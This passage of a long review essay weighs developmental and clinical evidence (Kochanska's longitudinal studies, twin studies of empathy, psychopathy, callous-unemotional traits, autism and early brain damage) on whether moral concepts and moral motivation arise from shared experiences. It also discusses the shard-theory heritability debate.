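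## Long-term family and twin studies: whether guilt, rules and concern come from the same experiences

When one toddler pushes another over, one parent points out that the other child is crying, a second shouts, and a third moves them apart. If children learn what is wrong and come to care about it through the same experiences, these differences in how parents respond should affect both the learning and the caring. Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, and her group looked for such effects in three long-term studies of about 100 families each. The studies began when the children were infants or toddlers and relied mostly on observations of the children's behavior.

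### Rigged toys and forbidden shelves

Guilt is hard to observe in small children because it is rare and has no distinctive facial expression. Kochanska's team therefore staged accidents. An experimenter shows the child an object, explains that it is special to her, and gets the child to promise to be careful. The object, which the team has rigged, then falls apart in the child's hands. The experimenter expresses mild regret, waits a minute, asks what happened and leaves the room for 30 seconds. She comes back with a "repaired" copy and reassures the child. Coders record whether the child looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologizes.

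In *Guilt in young children* (2002), Kochanska's team reported on 106 children who went through these mishaps at 22, 33 and 45 months. Children who reacted strongly in one session tended to react strongly in the next and at later ages. Those who showed more guilt broke fewer rules at 56 months.

But the scores may include more than guilt. Nikolić and Hepach (2026), in *The expression of self-conscious emotions*, interpret looking away and avoiding the experimenter as signs of shame, the feeling of being a bad person rather than of having done a bad thing. Even a child who tries to repair the damage may only feel sorry for the owner. In an experiment Nikolić and Hepach describe, children either seemed to have knocked over someone's block tower by accident or saw an adult do it. Three-year-olds tried harder to make up for the damage when they seemed to have caused it, but two-year-olds didn't.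 So at 22 months, the mishap task may measure sympathy, shame or alarm. Kochanska and Aksan accept that young children show a mixture of bad feelings after a mishap, and think it is too early to separate them.

The researchers observed whether children followed rules by tempting them to break them. *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) describes a study in which 108 mothers brought their children to a laboratory living room with a shelf of very attractive toys within reach. The mother told the child not to touch the toys and enforced the ban throughout the visit. At the end, the child spent eight minutes alone with the shelf. The older children also had to finish tidying up another set of toys while their mother was in the next room. In other tasks, children played for prizes in a game that was almost impossible to win without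 cheating.

### Guilt and rule-following as separate traits

In 2005 Aksan and Kochanska tested whether guilt and rule-following are parts of one trait. They measured children's distress after damaging something or hurting someone, and how well the children followed rules in three situations where nobody was watching. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. Two moderately correlated factors fit the data best, one for moral emotion and one for rule-following. They found the same structure in the children's third and fourth years, and children who scored high on a factor in one year tended to score high on it in the next.

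However, the factors explained less than half of the variation in each measure. Most of the variation in whether children touched the forbidden toys, for example, was either specific to that situation or measurement error. Kochanska and Aksan (2004), in *Conscience in Childhood*, described a growing view of conscience as "a coherent system of causally related components". The 2005 results support only a loose coherence, and correlations between the parts can't show that one causes another.

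Neither factor is a moral concept. Kochanska's group also studied moral cognition, meaning a child's understanding of rules and of what happens when someone breaks them. But Kochanska and Aksan left it out of their overview of the three studies because it emerges later and depends on other influences in addition to temperament and upbringing. This implies that understanding and guilt share some of their sources. Some of the additional influences may have little to do with morality. For example, a child needs a fair amount of language to answer questions about a hypothetical wrong, but can look miserable over a broken toy without using any language.

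### Committed and situational compliance

Kochanska distinguishes two ways in which children obey, and this is her most useful idea for the question of a shared source. In *committed compliance*, the child adopts the mother's aim and pursues it without reminders. Told to tidy up, it moves from one pile of toys to the next and perhaps claps when a toy lands in the basket. Near a shelf of forbidden toys, it looks at them, says "no-no toys" and turns away. In *situational compliance*, the child cooperates only while the mother keeps up the pressure. It puts a toy away when she insists and then starts to play, or it stops touching the shelf but soon goes back to it.

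Kochanska and colleagues found that only committed compliance predicted whether children kept to the rules when they were alone, both at the same age and later. This fits with situational compliance depending on the mother's presence. The finding may be partly circular, since a child who turns away from the shelf without a reminder while its mother is there is already regulating itself. But the researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that forceful mothers might have children who are both less willing to cooperate and less inclined to follow rules alone. The link remained after they controlled for how forceful each mother was.

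A child's willingness also depended on the kind of demand. Committed compliance was fairly stable from one age to the next within one type of task, but toddlers who willingly left the shelf alone were not reliably the ones who later tidied up willingly. Willing refraining also predicted whether children would refrain when alone better than it predicted whether they would tidy when alone. Shard theory would predict this dependence on context, but so would the simpler explanation that giving up something pleasant and carrying on with something dull require different abilities. Tidying up was much harder for the children at every age.

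It is unclear whether this kind of obedience can become moral motivation, because the laboratory rules are poor examples of morality. Touching a toy on a shelf hurts no one, and the mother could lift the ban whenever she liked, so the rule is a convention by Turiel and Smetana's test. A child who follows it when alone has internalized something, but it may be loyalty to the mother or a habit of doing as she asks.

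According to Kochanska and Aksan, children who showed more committed compliance also gave more "moral" solutions to made-up dilemmas in which a character's interests conflicted with someone else's welfare. Committed compliance therefore predicts both how children act and what they recommend, as one would expect if both came from the same experiences with the parent. But the children were asked what a character should do, and as Nunner-Winkler and Sodian warn, their answers may depend on what they want as well as on what they understand. A better test would measure whether children with more committed compliance also distinguish more sharply between hitting and wearing pajamas to school.

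### Fearfulness, self-control and the parent's warmth

Kochanska expected fearfulness to matter most for guilt, and effortful control for rule-following. If a child's temperament does affect the two differently, that would suggest they don't come entirely from the same experiences. Her team measured fearfulness by showing toddlers odd masks and a room full of strange objects, and effortful control with tasks that required children to wait, slow down or lower their voices.

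The results largely agree. Fearful toddlers showed more guilt after the mishaps, and effortful control predicted rule-following from toddlerhood to early school age. But fearfulness also contributed to rule-following. Kochanska and Aksan report that fearful children became more anxious while breaking a rule, and that this anxiety predicted better behavior. Fearfulness was less stable than conscience, however, which is odd if conscience depends on it. Children's fearfulness at one age correlated only .2 to .4 with their fearfulness at the next, compared with .3 to .6 for the measures of conscience.

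The family influences on guilt and rule-following overlap more than the temperamental ones. Mothers who relied on *power assertion* (threats, force and commands) had children who showed less guilt and followed rules less well when alone. Children showed more guilt and followed rules better when they and their mothers enjoyed each other's company and responded readily to each other. The researchers could trace part of the path from this kind of relationship to rule-following. Pairs who got on well in the first two years had children who enjoyed being with their mothers in the third year, and these children were better behaved at about five. This resembles shard theory's example of the friend's smile. The mother's company is rewarding, and the child comes to value what goes with it, including her rules.

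So guilt and rule-following, the two parts of conscience, probably share some sources in the family. But the same parenting affects children differently. Kochanska found that gentle discipline predicted rule-following mainly in fearful children, and replicated this with a measure of how strongly children's skin responded to emotional scenes. Her explanation is that a mild rebuke makes a fearful child uneasy enough to pay attention. A fearless child hardly reacts, and if the mother increases the pressure to get a reaction, the child becomes angry and resents her. For fearless children, a secure and responsive relationship with the mother predicted rule-following better than gentle discipline did.

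This complicates the idea that moral knowledge and moral motivation come from the same experiences. A fearful child and a fearless child who hear the same rebuke presumably both learn that their mother disapproves, but the rebuke affects their behavior differently when she is gone. The experience may still be the source of both the knowledge and the motive, though how strongly it motivates depends on the child.

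### Rules, concern and the moral self

The experiments so far mostly concern rules and accidents. Kochanska, Koenig and colleagues (2010) also studied concern for others in *Children's conscience during toddler and preschool years*. They observed 100 children at 25, 38 and 52 months, measuring how well the children kept to each parent's rules when alone and how much concern they showed when each parent pretended to be in distress. At 67 months, the children described themselves in an interview with puppets, which measured the *moral self*, or how far a child sees itself as someone who behaves well and cares about doing so. At 80 months, parents and teachers rated the children's behavior.

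Children who had followed their parents' rules behaved better years later. For the mother's rules, the moral self mediated this effect, meaning children who followed her rules came to see themselves as good, and those who saw themselves as good behaved better. Concern for the mother also predicted good behavior later, but the moral self did not mediate that effect.

One interpretation is that rules and concern influence behavior by different routes. A child who has adopted their mother's rules may behave well partly to live up to their idea of themselves, much as Blasi thought adults do. A child who feels for others may not need such an idea, because a crying friend is reason enough to help. That would be evidence against treating conscience as one thing with one origin. But although the researchers didn't detect a path from concern through the moral self, with 100 children they could have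 missed a weak one. The path for rules isn't fully established either, since in an earlier study of Kochanska's the moral self mediated the effect of willing obedience for boys but not for girls.

### Induction: one scene, two lessons

Martin Hoffman, who described the stages by which infants come to feel empathy for others, also proposed that parents turn this empathy into a moral motive through *induction*. After a child has hurt someone, the parent points to the victim and explains what the child did: "Look, she's crying because you pushed her." Of the experiences psychologists have studied, induction is the best candidate for teaching a moral concept and moral concern together.

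According to Hoffman, induction works because the child already feels something when another child cries. The parent's words draw attention to the crying and make clear that the child caused it. Guilt is this feeling for the victim combined with knowing that one is to blame. After many such scenes, just thinking of pushing someone revives some of the guilt, and the child holds back. Meanwhile, the child has learned a reason that applies to new cases. If pushing is wrong because it hurts, then so is biting, even if nobody has mentioned it.

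With too little pressure, the child doesn't stop to listen, and with too much, it thinks about its own fear or anger instead of the victim. Power assertion alone also gives the child the wrong reason not to push. If its mother simply slaps its hand, the child learns that pushing leads to a slap, so it has no reason to hold back when she isn't looking.

In 1979 Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King published a study of mothers' records of what happened when their toddlers hurt someone or saw someone hurt. Toddlers whose mothers explained the harm with strong feeling were more likely to make amends. They were also more likely to comfort people they hadn't hurt, so the explanations seem to have been linked to general concern, not just a wish to placate an angry mother. This gives Hoffman's account some support, but the group was small, and the mothers who gave the explanations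 also reported their effects.

Kochanska's results also fit Hoffman's account, but they concern power assertion more than induction. A mother who seldom threatens her child may distract the child, bargain or let things go instead of explaining, so evidence against harsh discipline isn't necessarily evidence for explanation.

More recent studies of explanations are less favorable. The review *Developing kind emotions in caring environments* (Speidel, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-term study of toddlers in which highly inhibited children were less empathic if their mothers reasoned with them more. Inhibition around new people and things is much the same trait as Kochanska's fearfulness, yet in her studies gentle discipline worked particularly well for fearful children. The results may differ because Kochanska measured whether children kept to rules, while the later researchers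 measured empathy. Perhaps an inhibited child whose mother explains how much he has hurt someone becomes too upset to think about the other child, but follows the rule next time to avoid the feeling. If that is right, the same conversation could strengthen obedience and weaken concern. This is only a possibility, though, because the two results come from different studies with different measures, and reasoning isn't quite the same as gentle discipline.

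Concern also seems to have a source that has little to do with right and wrong. Speidel and colleagues describe a study by Davidov and Grusec in which mothers who responded well to their children's distress had more empathic children. General warmth didn't predict empathy in that study, though other studies do link the two. Similarly, infants whose mothers responded better to their distress at three and six months showed more empathy at 12 and 18 months. A mother who picks up a crying three-month-old isn't teaching the infant that anything is wrong. If her response helps concern grow, then some experiences that lead children to care about others don't teach them moral concepts.

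That leaves room for induction later, when children already feel concern and an explanation could connect it to an idea of wrong. Researchers could test this by training some parents, chosen at random, to explain the victim's hurt, then checking whether their children became better at telling moral rules from conventions and more willing to give something up for others. An improvement in both would be good evidence of a shared source. If only one improved, induction would still be useful to parents, but children would not be learning both from the single scene Hoffman describes.

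### Parenting or inheritance

Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell what parents teach from what they pass on in their genes. An even-tempered mother may have an even-tempered child because he inherited her disposition. Children also affect how their parents treat them, as when a defiant child provokes threats. Speidel and colleagues describe a study in which mothers of boys who showed more concern later reasoned with them less, perhaps because they saw no need to. A researcher who looked only at the boys' later behavior might conclude that reasoning does little good.

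Kochanska's team dealt with part of this problem. Power assertion was still linked to poor rule-following after they controlled for the child's defiance, and it predicted later guilt after they controlled for earlier guilt. This makes it less likely that the links arise simply because difficult children provoke harsh discipline. But these controls don't rule out the influence of shared genes, which could affect both the mother's temper and the child's later development.

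Twin studies can help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, but both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike in empathy than fraternal twins, genes probably explain the difference. Doubling the gap between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins gives a rough estimate of *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in a group that is due to genetic differences. The shared environment is whatever else makes twins alike. The nonshared environment is whatever makes even identical twins differ, including measurement error.

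Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (2008), in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, used this method with 409 pairs of twins in Colorado. At 14, 20, 24 and 36 months, each twin saw its mother and an examiner pretend to get hurt, for instance by catching a finger in a clipboard, with the other twin out of the way. Coders rated the child's concern and its efforts to understand what had happened, such as looking from the injury to the face or asking "Does it hurt?" Different coders rated the two twins in a pair, so that the first twin's reaction couldn't influence the rating of the second.

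At 14 months, the correlations between twins averaged .35 for identical pairs and .32 for fraternal pairs, which leaves almost no room for genes. At 36 months they averaged .33 and .19. Knafo and colleagues then estimated the influences on a common empathy factor, meaning whatever concern and inquiry toward both adults have in common:

| Age | Genes | Shared environment | Nonshared environment and error |
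|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| 20 months | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| 24 months | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| 36 months | 47% | 0% | 53% |

The figures only tentatively suggest that the family matters a great deal at first and not at all two years later. At 24 months, the data were compatible with a genetic influence of anywhere from 0 to 74%. At 36 months, the common factor accounted for only 40% of the variation in concern for the mother and 13% of the variation in concern for the examiner. When the researchers analyzed a simple average of the empathy scores instead, genes explained about a quarter of the differences at 24 and 36 months, and the shared environment still explained 9% at 36 months. Some of the early similarity between twins may also come from the test itself, because both twins watched the same mother pretend to be hurt, and some mothers pretend more convincingly than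 others.

Parents can influence their children even when the estimate for the shared environment is low. If a mother explains the harm only to the twin who did the pushing, that counts as nonshared environment, as does an explanation that one twin takes to heart and the other ignores. Kochanska's findings on fearful and fearless children suggest that such different responses may be common.

The study comes closer than Kochanska's to comparing the origins of understanding and caring. Children who showed more concern for someone also tried harder to find out what was wrong, with correlations averaging .48 for the mother and .32 for the examiner. Both behaviors belonged to the common factor, so they shared some of their sources. But from 20 months on, genes also had effects on inquiry that were weaker or absent for concern. So even at this simple level, understanding and caring have partly shared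 and partly separate origins. However, the toddlers were trying to understand an injury, and a child can understand that a finger hurts without having any concept of moral wrong.

The researchers also asked why more empathic children help more. The correlation between empathy and helping or comforting was modest, .12 at 14 months and .27 to .29 later. At most ages, the nonshared environment accounted for all or most of it. This might mean that each twin's own experiences, such as getting a hug for comforting someone, connect empathy with helping. But the team scored empathy and helping from the same few minutes of video. A twin who was tired or distracted that day would have scored low on both, which would also count as nonshared environment.

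### Miller's criticism of shard theory

If children inherit part of their concern for others, they don't build all of it from experience. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised this kind of objection to shard theory in his LessWrong essay *The heritability of human values* (2022). Pope and Turner assume that people are born with fairly simple reward circuits and that the brain learns most of its other circuits from scratch, which Miller calls close to a blank-slate view. He points to twin and adoption studies in which moral, political and religious values are moderately heritable, while growing up in the same family makes people only slightly more alike. He also argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest, but it often rises.

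Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose account of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, replied that genes can affect values *through* learning. If people inherit somewhat different reward circuits, they will find different things rewarding, and over time each will settle into the company, ideas and habits that suit them. Byrnes imagines a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who grows up without hearing any. Her views won't show the influence of her genes until she meets those ideas as an adult. On this account, heritability should rise with age.

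Pope said that he had never meant to defend a blank slate, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory restricts how genes can have this influence. A child's concept of death, for example, forms during learning, in brain cells that probably differ from one person to the next, so the genome can't specify in advance a connection between those cells and fear. It has to work indirectly, for instance by making pain unpleasant and heights frightening. By the same reasoning, genes might make the sound of crying unpleasant and smiles rewarding, but couldn't directly make a child care about unfairness.

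Miller was not persuaded by this last step. He answered that genes build hands and immune systems through developmental processes nobody fully understands, so our failure to imagine how they could build an abstract fear is no evidence that they can't. He added that animals reliably come to avoid predators and care for their young, however hard it is to explain how genes wire their brains to do so. Turner agreed that evolution shapes people to avoid death, but maintained that it doesn't do so with a circuit that responds only to the thought of death. They were partly arguing about different things, since Miller was mainly interested in what evolution achieves, and Pope and Turner in how a brain develops.

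The reply does answer the argument from heritability, because a heritable value need not be inborn. As one commenter remarked, playing basketball is probably heritable too, because height is. Studies within a single culture also can't detect what everyone in that culture learns, because they measure only differences between people. Kochanska's fearful toddlers show how a gene could work the way Byrnes describes. To the extent that they inherited their fearfulness, genes made breaking a rule more unpleasant, and the unpleasantness taught them to behave.

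But Byrnes's explanation for rising heritability fits adults better than toddlers. Knafo and colleagues found that genetic influence on empathy first appeared between 14 and 24 months, when children have little say in where they go or whom they meet. They suggest that genes affect abilities that mature in this period, such as telling one's own feelings from someone else's. Byrnes allows for inborn rewards that change as the body matures, as sex drive does at puberty, so he could accept a similar account of empathy. But that account would explain the change by maturation and leave less for learning to explain.

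Pope says that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. If so, the twin studies can't support the theory any more than they can count against it. A more informative twin study would measure concern and moral concepts in the same children, a few years older than those in Colorado, and test why the two go together. If the twin who showed more concern also understood moral concepts better, even in identical pairs, genes and a common upbringing couldn't explain the link, and researchers could look for a shared source in the experiences that differed between the twins.

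## Atypical development: callous traits, psychopathy, autism and early brain damage

In most children, concern for others and an understanding of right and wrong develop together, so it is hard to tell whether either depends on the other. A few people have unusually little of one of them. If someone who feels almost nothing for other people still knows how hitting a classmate differs from breaking the dress code, then moral concepts and moral motivation are separable. But the two may depend on each other if people who don't care about others also never fully understand what is wrong.

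The age at which someone comes to lack concern for others also matters. People who have felt little of it since early childhood can show whether moral concepts develop without concern. By 40, a person's moral concepts have had decades to form, so someone who loses concern through a brain injury at that age can show only whether the concepts survive without it.

### Psychopathic offenders and the teacher's permission

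Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, describes psychopathy as a developmental disorder in which people feel little guilt, empathy or attachment, act on impulse and behave antisocially. Like people with several other psychiatric conditions, they are more likely to lash out when threatened or frustrated, but they are also unusually ready to hurt others to get something, as a mugger does. They seem to be good examples of people who know that an act is wrong and don't care.

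In 1995 the psychologist James Blair questioned whether psychopaths know right from wrong. He gave psychopathic offenders the moral/conventional task that Turiel and Smetana had used with preschoolers. The offenders distinguished less between moral and conventional violations than a comparison group did.

But as Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, Blair's offenders tended to say that no violation was acceptable, whoever allowed it. Someone who sees hitting as just another broken rule should say that it is fine if the teacher allows it. The group was small, and offenders have good reason to sound strict when a psychologist asks them about right and wrong. Alternatively, they may have been unable to tell which rules an authority can change, and treated them all as fixed to be safe. Only in that case would their answers be evidence of a missing concept.

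### How a victim's distress could teach a child what is wrong

Blair had predicted that psychopaths would fail the task. Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent signals submission, and he proposed that people have a similar *violence inhibition mechanism*. Blair, Marsh and colleagues (2006) explain how it would work in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*. A sad or frightened face increases a child's physiological arousal, draws the child's attention and usually makes the child freeze. When the child hits someone who then cries, this unpleasant reaction is paired with the idea of hitting. After enough such episodes, the idea of hitting becomes unpleasant by itself.

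The theory also explains why a teacher's permission doesn't make hitting acceptable to children. The victim would still cry, so the idea of hitting stays unpleasant. Talking in class makes nobody cry. In Blair's account, children avoid it because they expect people in authority to be angry, and they stop expecting anger once the teacher lifts the rule. This fits well with an experiment in which Smetana gave acts made-up names, so that participants could classify them only by their consequences. Participants treated an act as a moral violation if a child had "done dool" and made another child cry, but as a breach of convention if the teacher had told off the child who did it.

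This account makes the most definite claim so far about a shared source for moral concepts and moral motivation. By seeing others in distress, the child learns which acts are wrong because they hurt and becomes reluctant to do them. A child who hardly reacts to distress should therefore acquire neither the knowledge nor the reluctance. Blair supports this by citing evidence that people with psychopathy have weaker bodily reactions to others' distress and are worse at recognizing sad and fearful faces. In the later version of the theory, the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, learns to link acts with the victim's distress. It then passes this expectation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps guide decisions.

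The philosopher Shaun Nichols rightly objects that an aversion to suffering isn't enough for a concept of wrong. Earthquakes make people cry, and the thought of one is unpleasant, but nobody thinks an earthquake did anything wrong. A victim's distress can at most teach a child which acts are bad in the way that earthquakes are bad. The child still needs to learn, perhaps from adults, that people mustn't cause such distress and are to blame when they do.

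A weak reaction to distress may be partly inherited. Blair describes a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins in which genes accounted for 67% of the differences in callous-unemotional traits at age seven. This is consistent with a theory of learning. As in Byrnes's reply to Miller, genes could make other children's tears less unpleasant to a child, who would then learn less from them.

### Tests that are harder to fake

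An offender who condemns everything to make a good impression will fail Blair's original task even if he can tell moral violations from conventional ones. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made that strategy harder by using a forced-choice format with 109 imprisoned offenders. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they told the two apart, but some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ.

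The researchers conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. This is weaker than saying that they do know, and it is the right conclusion to draw from a total psychopathy score. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral dilemmas, reports that the components of psychopathy can relate to moral decisions in opposite directions, so their effects may cancel out in a total. Still, Blair's theory implies that people with severe psychopathy should have obvious trouble with the task, and in this much larger group they didn't.

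Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They examined Kohlberg's kind of moral reasoning and responses to *sacrificial dilemmas*, such as whether to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop a runaway train from killing five people. They did not analyze the moral/conventional task. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more unusual answers to the dilemmas (a correlation of .16) and reasoned slightly less maturely (.10), though the reasoning result could be due to chance (p = .11). Across both kinds of test the correlation was .14, so psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

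Even that estimate may be too high, because the correlation was .18 in published studies but only .03 in unpublished ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as a sign of abnormal moral judgment, but many philosophers would make the same choice, and they have the concept of wrong. However, many of the participants were students or other volunteers, so the average may understate how much people with severe psychopathy differ.

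In one of the 23 studies, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged such dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, which Marshall and colleagues consider the simplest explanation of their own results. A separate analysis of 4,294 people also fits this explanation. When asked which considerations matter in deciding whether something is right or wrong, people with more psychopathic traits gave less importance to harm (a correlation of −.26) and fairness (−.17). But asking people how important harm is to them is close to asking how much they care about it, so this result is weak evidence about whether they have the concept.

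Dilemmas may also be a poor test of whether someone lacks a moral concept. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. When the researchers asked separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgments. This gives Blair's theory some support, since a person who doesn't react to other people's fear would have trouble learning what is wrong with frightening them.

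Someone can also answer correctly just by knowing what other people condemn. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, describes an experiment in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ in both their own standards and their understanding of society's. So the view that psychopaths know the rules perfectly and merely ignore them probably slightly overstates their understanding.

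### Callous-unemotional traits in adolescents

Psychologists usually avoid calling children psychopaths and instead measure callous-unemotional traits, which often come before psychopathy in adults. *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions* (Vasconcelos, Viding and colleagues, 2021) studied 47 boys aged 15 to 18 from an ordinary Portuguese school. The boys watched 27 short cartoons in which a young man hurts someone to get what he wants, such as pushing a person to the ground while running for a train. They rated from 0 to 20 how guilty they would feel if they did the same, and how wrong it would be.

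More callous boys felt less guilt and also judged the acts less wrong, although the researchers had expected a difference only in guilt. Each extra point on the questionnaire for callous-unemotional traits was associated with scores 0.18 points lower for guilt and 0.15 points lower for wrongness. The boys' questionnaire scores ranged from 7 to 36, so the most callous boy would score about five points lower than the least callous on guilt and four points lower on wrongness.

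The study's main finding is that guilt and judgments of wrongness were less closely linked in the callous boys. Boys with average callous traits rated an act about 0.6 points more wrong for each extra point of guilt they expected to feel about it. For boys who scored ten points above average on the questionnaire, the figure was roughly 0.5. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that callous boys rely less on emotion when judging acts, which would also explain why they took slightly longer to answer. The difference is modest, since guilt and judgment still went together in the callous boys.

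Another result suggests that judgments of wrongness and expected guilt have a common basis. Once the researchers controlled for expected guilt, each additional point on the questionnaire was associated with a drop of only 0.03 in wrongness ratings, instead of 0.15. The callous boys' milder judgments were therefore mostly associated with their weaker guilt. Perhaps people partly consult their feelings when judging how wrong something is, or perhaps a boy who thinks an act is trivial sees no reason to feel guilty about it. The researchers can't tell which, because they measured everything in one session. The questionnaire also includes an item on whether boys feel guilty when they do something wrong, which made a link with expected guilt almost inevitable.

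None of this shows that callous boys lack the concept of wrong. They rated the cartoons as somewhat less wrong, but a person can do that and still know that pushing people over is wrong even if a teacher allows it. By the researchers' estimates, even the most callous boy in the group would have rated the average cartoon nearly 14 out of 20 for wrongness and his expected guilt at almost 13. If his answers were honest, he wasn't short of moral motivation either.

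### Callous-unemotional traits in children and young offenders

Blair also gave the moral/conventional task to children with psychopathic tendencies, and Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam gave it to adolescent offenders. In both studies, those with more psychopathic traits had trouble distinguishing moral from conventional transgressions. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these young people thought that, with an adult's permission, hitting someone would be as acceptable as leaving the classroom. Blair's theory predicts this mistake, but his adult offenders didn't make it.

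Callous children may acquire the concept late, which would explain the difference between the ages. They would learn it from what people say and which acts get them into trouble, rather than from other children's tears. Children with callous-unemotional traits can usually tell what other people feel, even if they don't share the feeling, so they have what they need to learn this way. If this explanation is right, children can acquire moral concepts without concern for others, though they acquire them faster with it.

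Alternatively, callous children may only get better at giving acceptable answers as they grow up. Researchers found a wider range of unusual moral reasoning in juvenile offenders than studies have found in adults with psychopathic traits. In a post published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they say that either explanation could be right. To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to test the same callous children repeatedly into adulthood, using a task that is hard to fake.

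Smetana's research with preschoolers gives some reason to think that at least some callous children really have the moral concept. Among children with callous-unemotional traits, aggression grew in those who had trouble telling moral from conventional violations. If the others had only learned to say the right thing, it is not obvious why they would have behaved better.

### Autism

Many autistic children have difficulty working out what other people think or intend, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. In a 1996 study by Blair, autistic children still passed the moral/conventional task, which suggests that moral concepts don't depend on that ability.

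By contrast, people with psychopathy can usually work out what others think and feel but react little to their distress. Blair and colleagues conclude that a child can come to find harmful acts aversive without a theory of mind, although they think more complicated moral reasoning requires one. A child can notice that a classmate is crying without guessing at anyone's beliefs. Blair also uses autism to argue against the view that children work out the distinction through abstract reasoning, since autistic children make it even though they often have marked difficulty with planning and mental control.

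Autistic people have more trouble when a convention depends on what someone else might think. In a story by Margaret Dewey, a man in a park hears a stranger's baby crying and checks its diaper to see whether something is hurting it. Most people find this very inappropriate, because they imagine the parent coming back and suspecting him of harming the baby. Autistic people often don't see the problem. The man is trying to help, so someone who judges him only by his intentions has no reason to object.

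The evidence from autism therefore separates moral concepts from the ability to read minds, but not from concern for others. Nothing in Blair's results suggests that autistic children care less when someone gets hurt. If they react to distress as other children do, Blair's theory and any other account that starts from empathic concern would predict that they pass the task. Autistic children also differ a great deal from one another, and one study of a simple task can't show that all of them understand morality as other children do.

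### Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can leave a person's intelligence intact while changing how they treat other people. If the damage occurs in infancy, it also affects how the person learns. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 27 studies and found that earlier injuries generally did more harm to moral thinking. This is surprising because young children often recover better than adults from injuries to other parts of the brain.

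In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described a woman of 20 and a man of 23 with early brain damage. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a brain tumor from the man when he was three months old. Both had normal intelligence and came from stable homes, and their siblings had turned out well. Yet both stole, lied and sometimes attacked people, and neither showed any guilt. In Kohlberg's interview they reasoned at the preconventional level, mainly about how to avoid punishment.

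Six patients injured between the ages of 26 and 51 did much better in the interview and reasoned at the conventional level or above. Patients injured as adults also behaved better. The more than 25 whom Anderson's group had studied seldom stole or attacked anyone, and their bad decisions mostly hurt themselves.

Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues compared larger groups in 2014. According to the commentary *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* (Ulu, 2014), eight participants had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex by about age 16, and six had suffered it as adults. The comparison groups were nine people with early damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. All answered yes or no to questions about what they would do in 50 imaginary situations. Some situations offered a selfish gain for breaking a moral rule, for example by lying on a résumé to get a job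 or harming an annoying boss.

People with early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex accepted the selfish acts more often than any other group. Those with adult damage rejected them about as often as healthy people did. University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) reports that patients injured before age five accepted selfish acts most often, followed by those injured during their school years. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier data from prisoners and found that psychopathic offenders accepted more of these acts than other offenders did.

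The researchers think that this part of the brain lets children learn from experience that selfish acts are unpleasant. When a child grabs another child's toy, the other child protests and perhaps a parent steps in. Most children come to feel bad about grabbing, but a child with early damage doesn't. Once a person has learned the lesson, later damage doesn't remove it. If this is right, learning to care helps to build moral judgment in childhood, and the judgment can survive when the feeling fades. Moral concepts and moral motivation would then share a source but be separable in adults.

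The results from the six adult patients seem to support the last part of this. Their empathy and guilt were severely reduced, but they still knew the moral norms and rejected selfish acts.

### Judgment, willingness and the size of the samples

The problem with this interpretation is that the patients were asked what they would do ("Would you lie on your résumé?"), not whether it would be wrong. Lloyd and colleagues complain that studies of brain injury word this question in different ways, even though "would" invites a personal answer and "should" invites one about society's standards. A patient who says he would harm his boss may still know that it is wrong. If so, early damage weakened his moral motivation but may have left his moral concepts intact. By the same reasoning, the adult patients' refusals may mean that they kept some moral motivation as well as the judgment.

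The early-injured patients' other answers support the same conclusion. Like the comparison groups, they usually accepted lying or a similar act when it would save other people from harm. The University of Iowa takes this to mean that they appreciate other people's welfare but have trouble weighing it against their own interests. A person who appreciates that harm to others matters has at least the beginnings of the moral concept.

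Kohlberg's interview partly measures motives, so it is no better a test of whether early damage impairs moral concepts. B.W., the patient born with damage to this region, also did badly in the interview but could still tell moral violations from conventional ones. So early damage doesn't always prevent a child from acquiring a basic concept of wrong, though it may be more likely to impair the mature reasoning that Kohlberg looked for.

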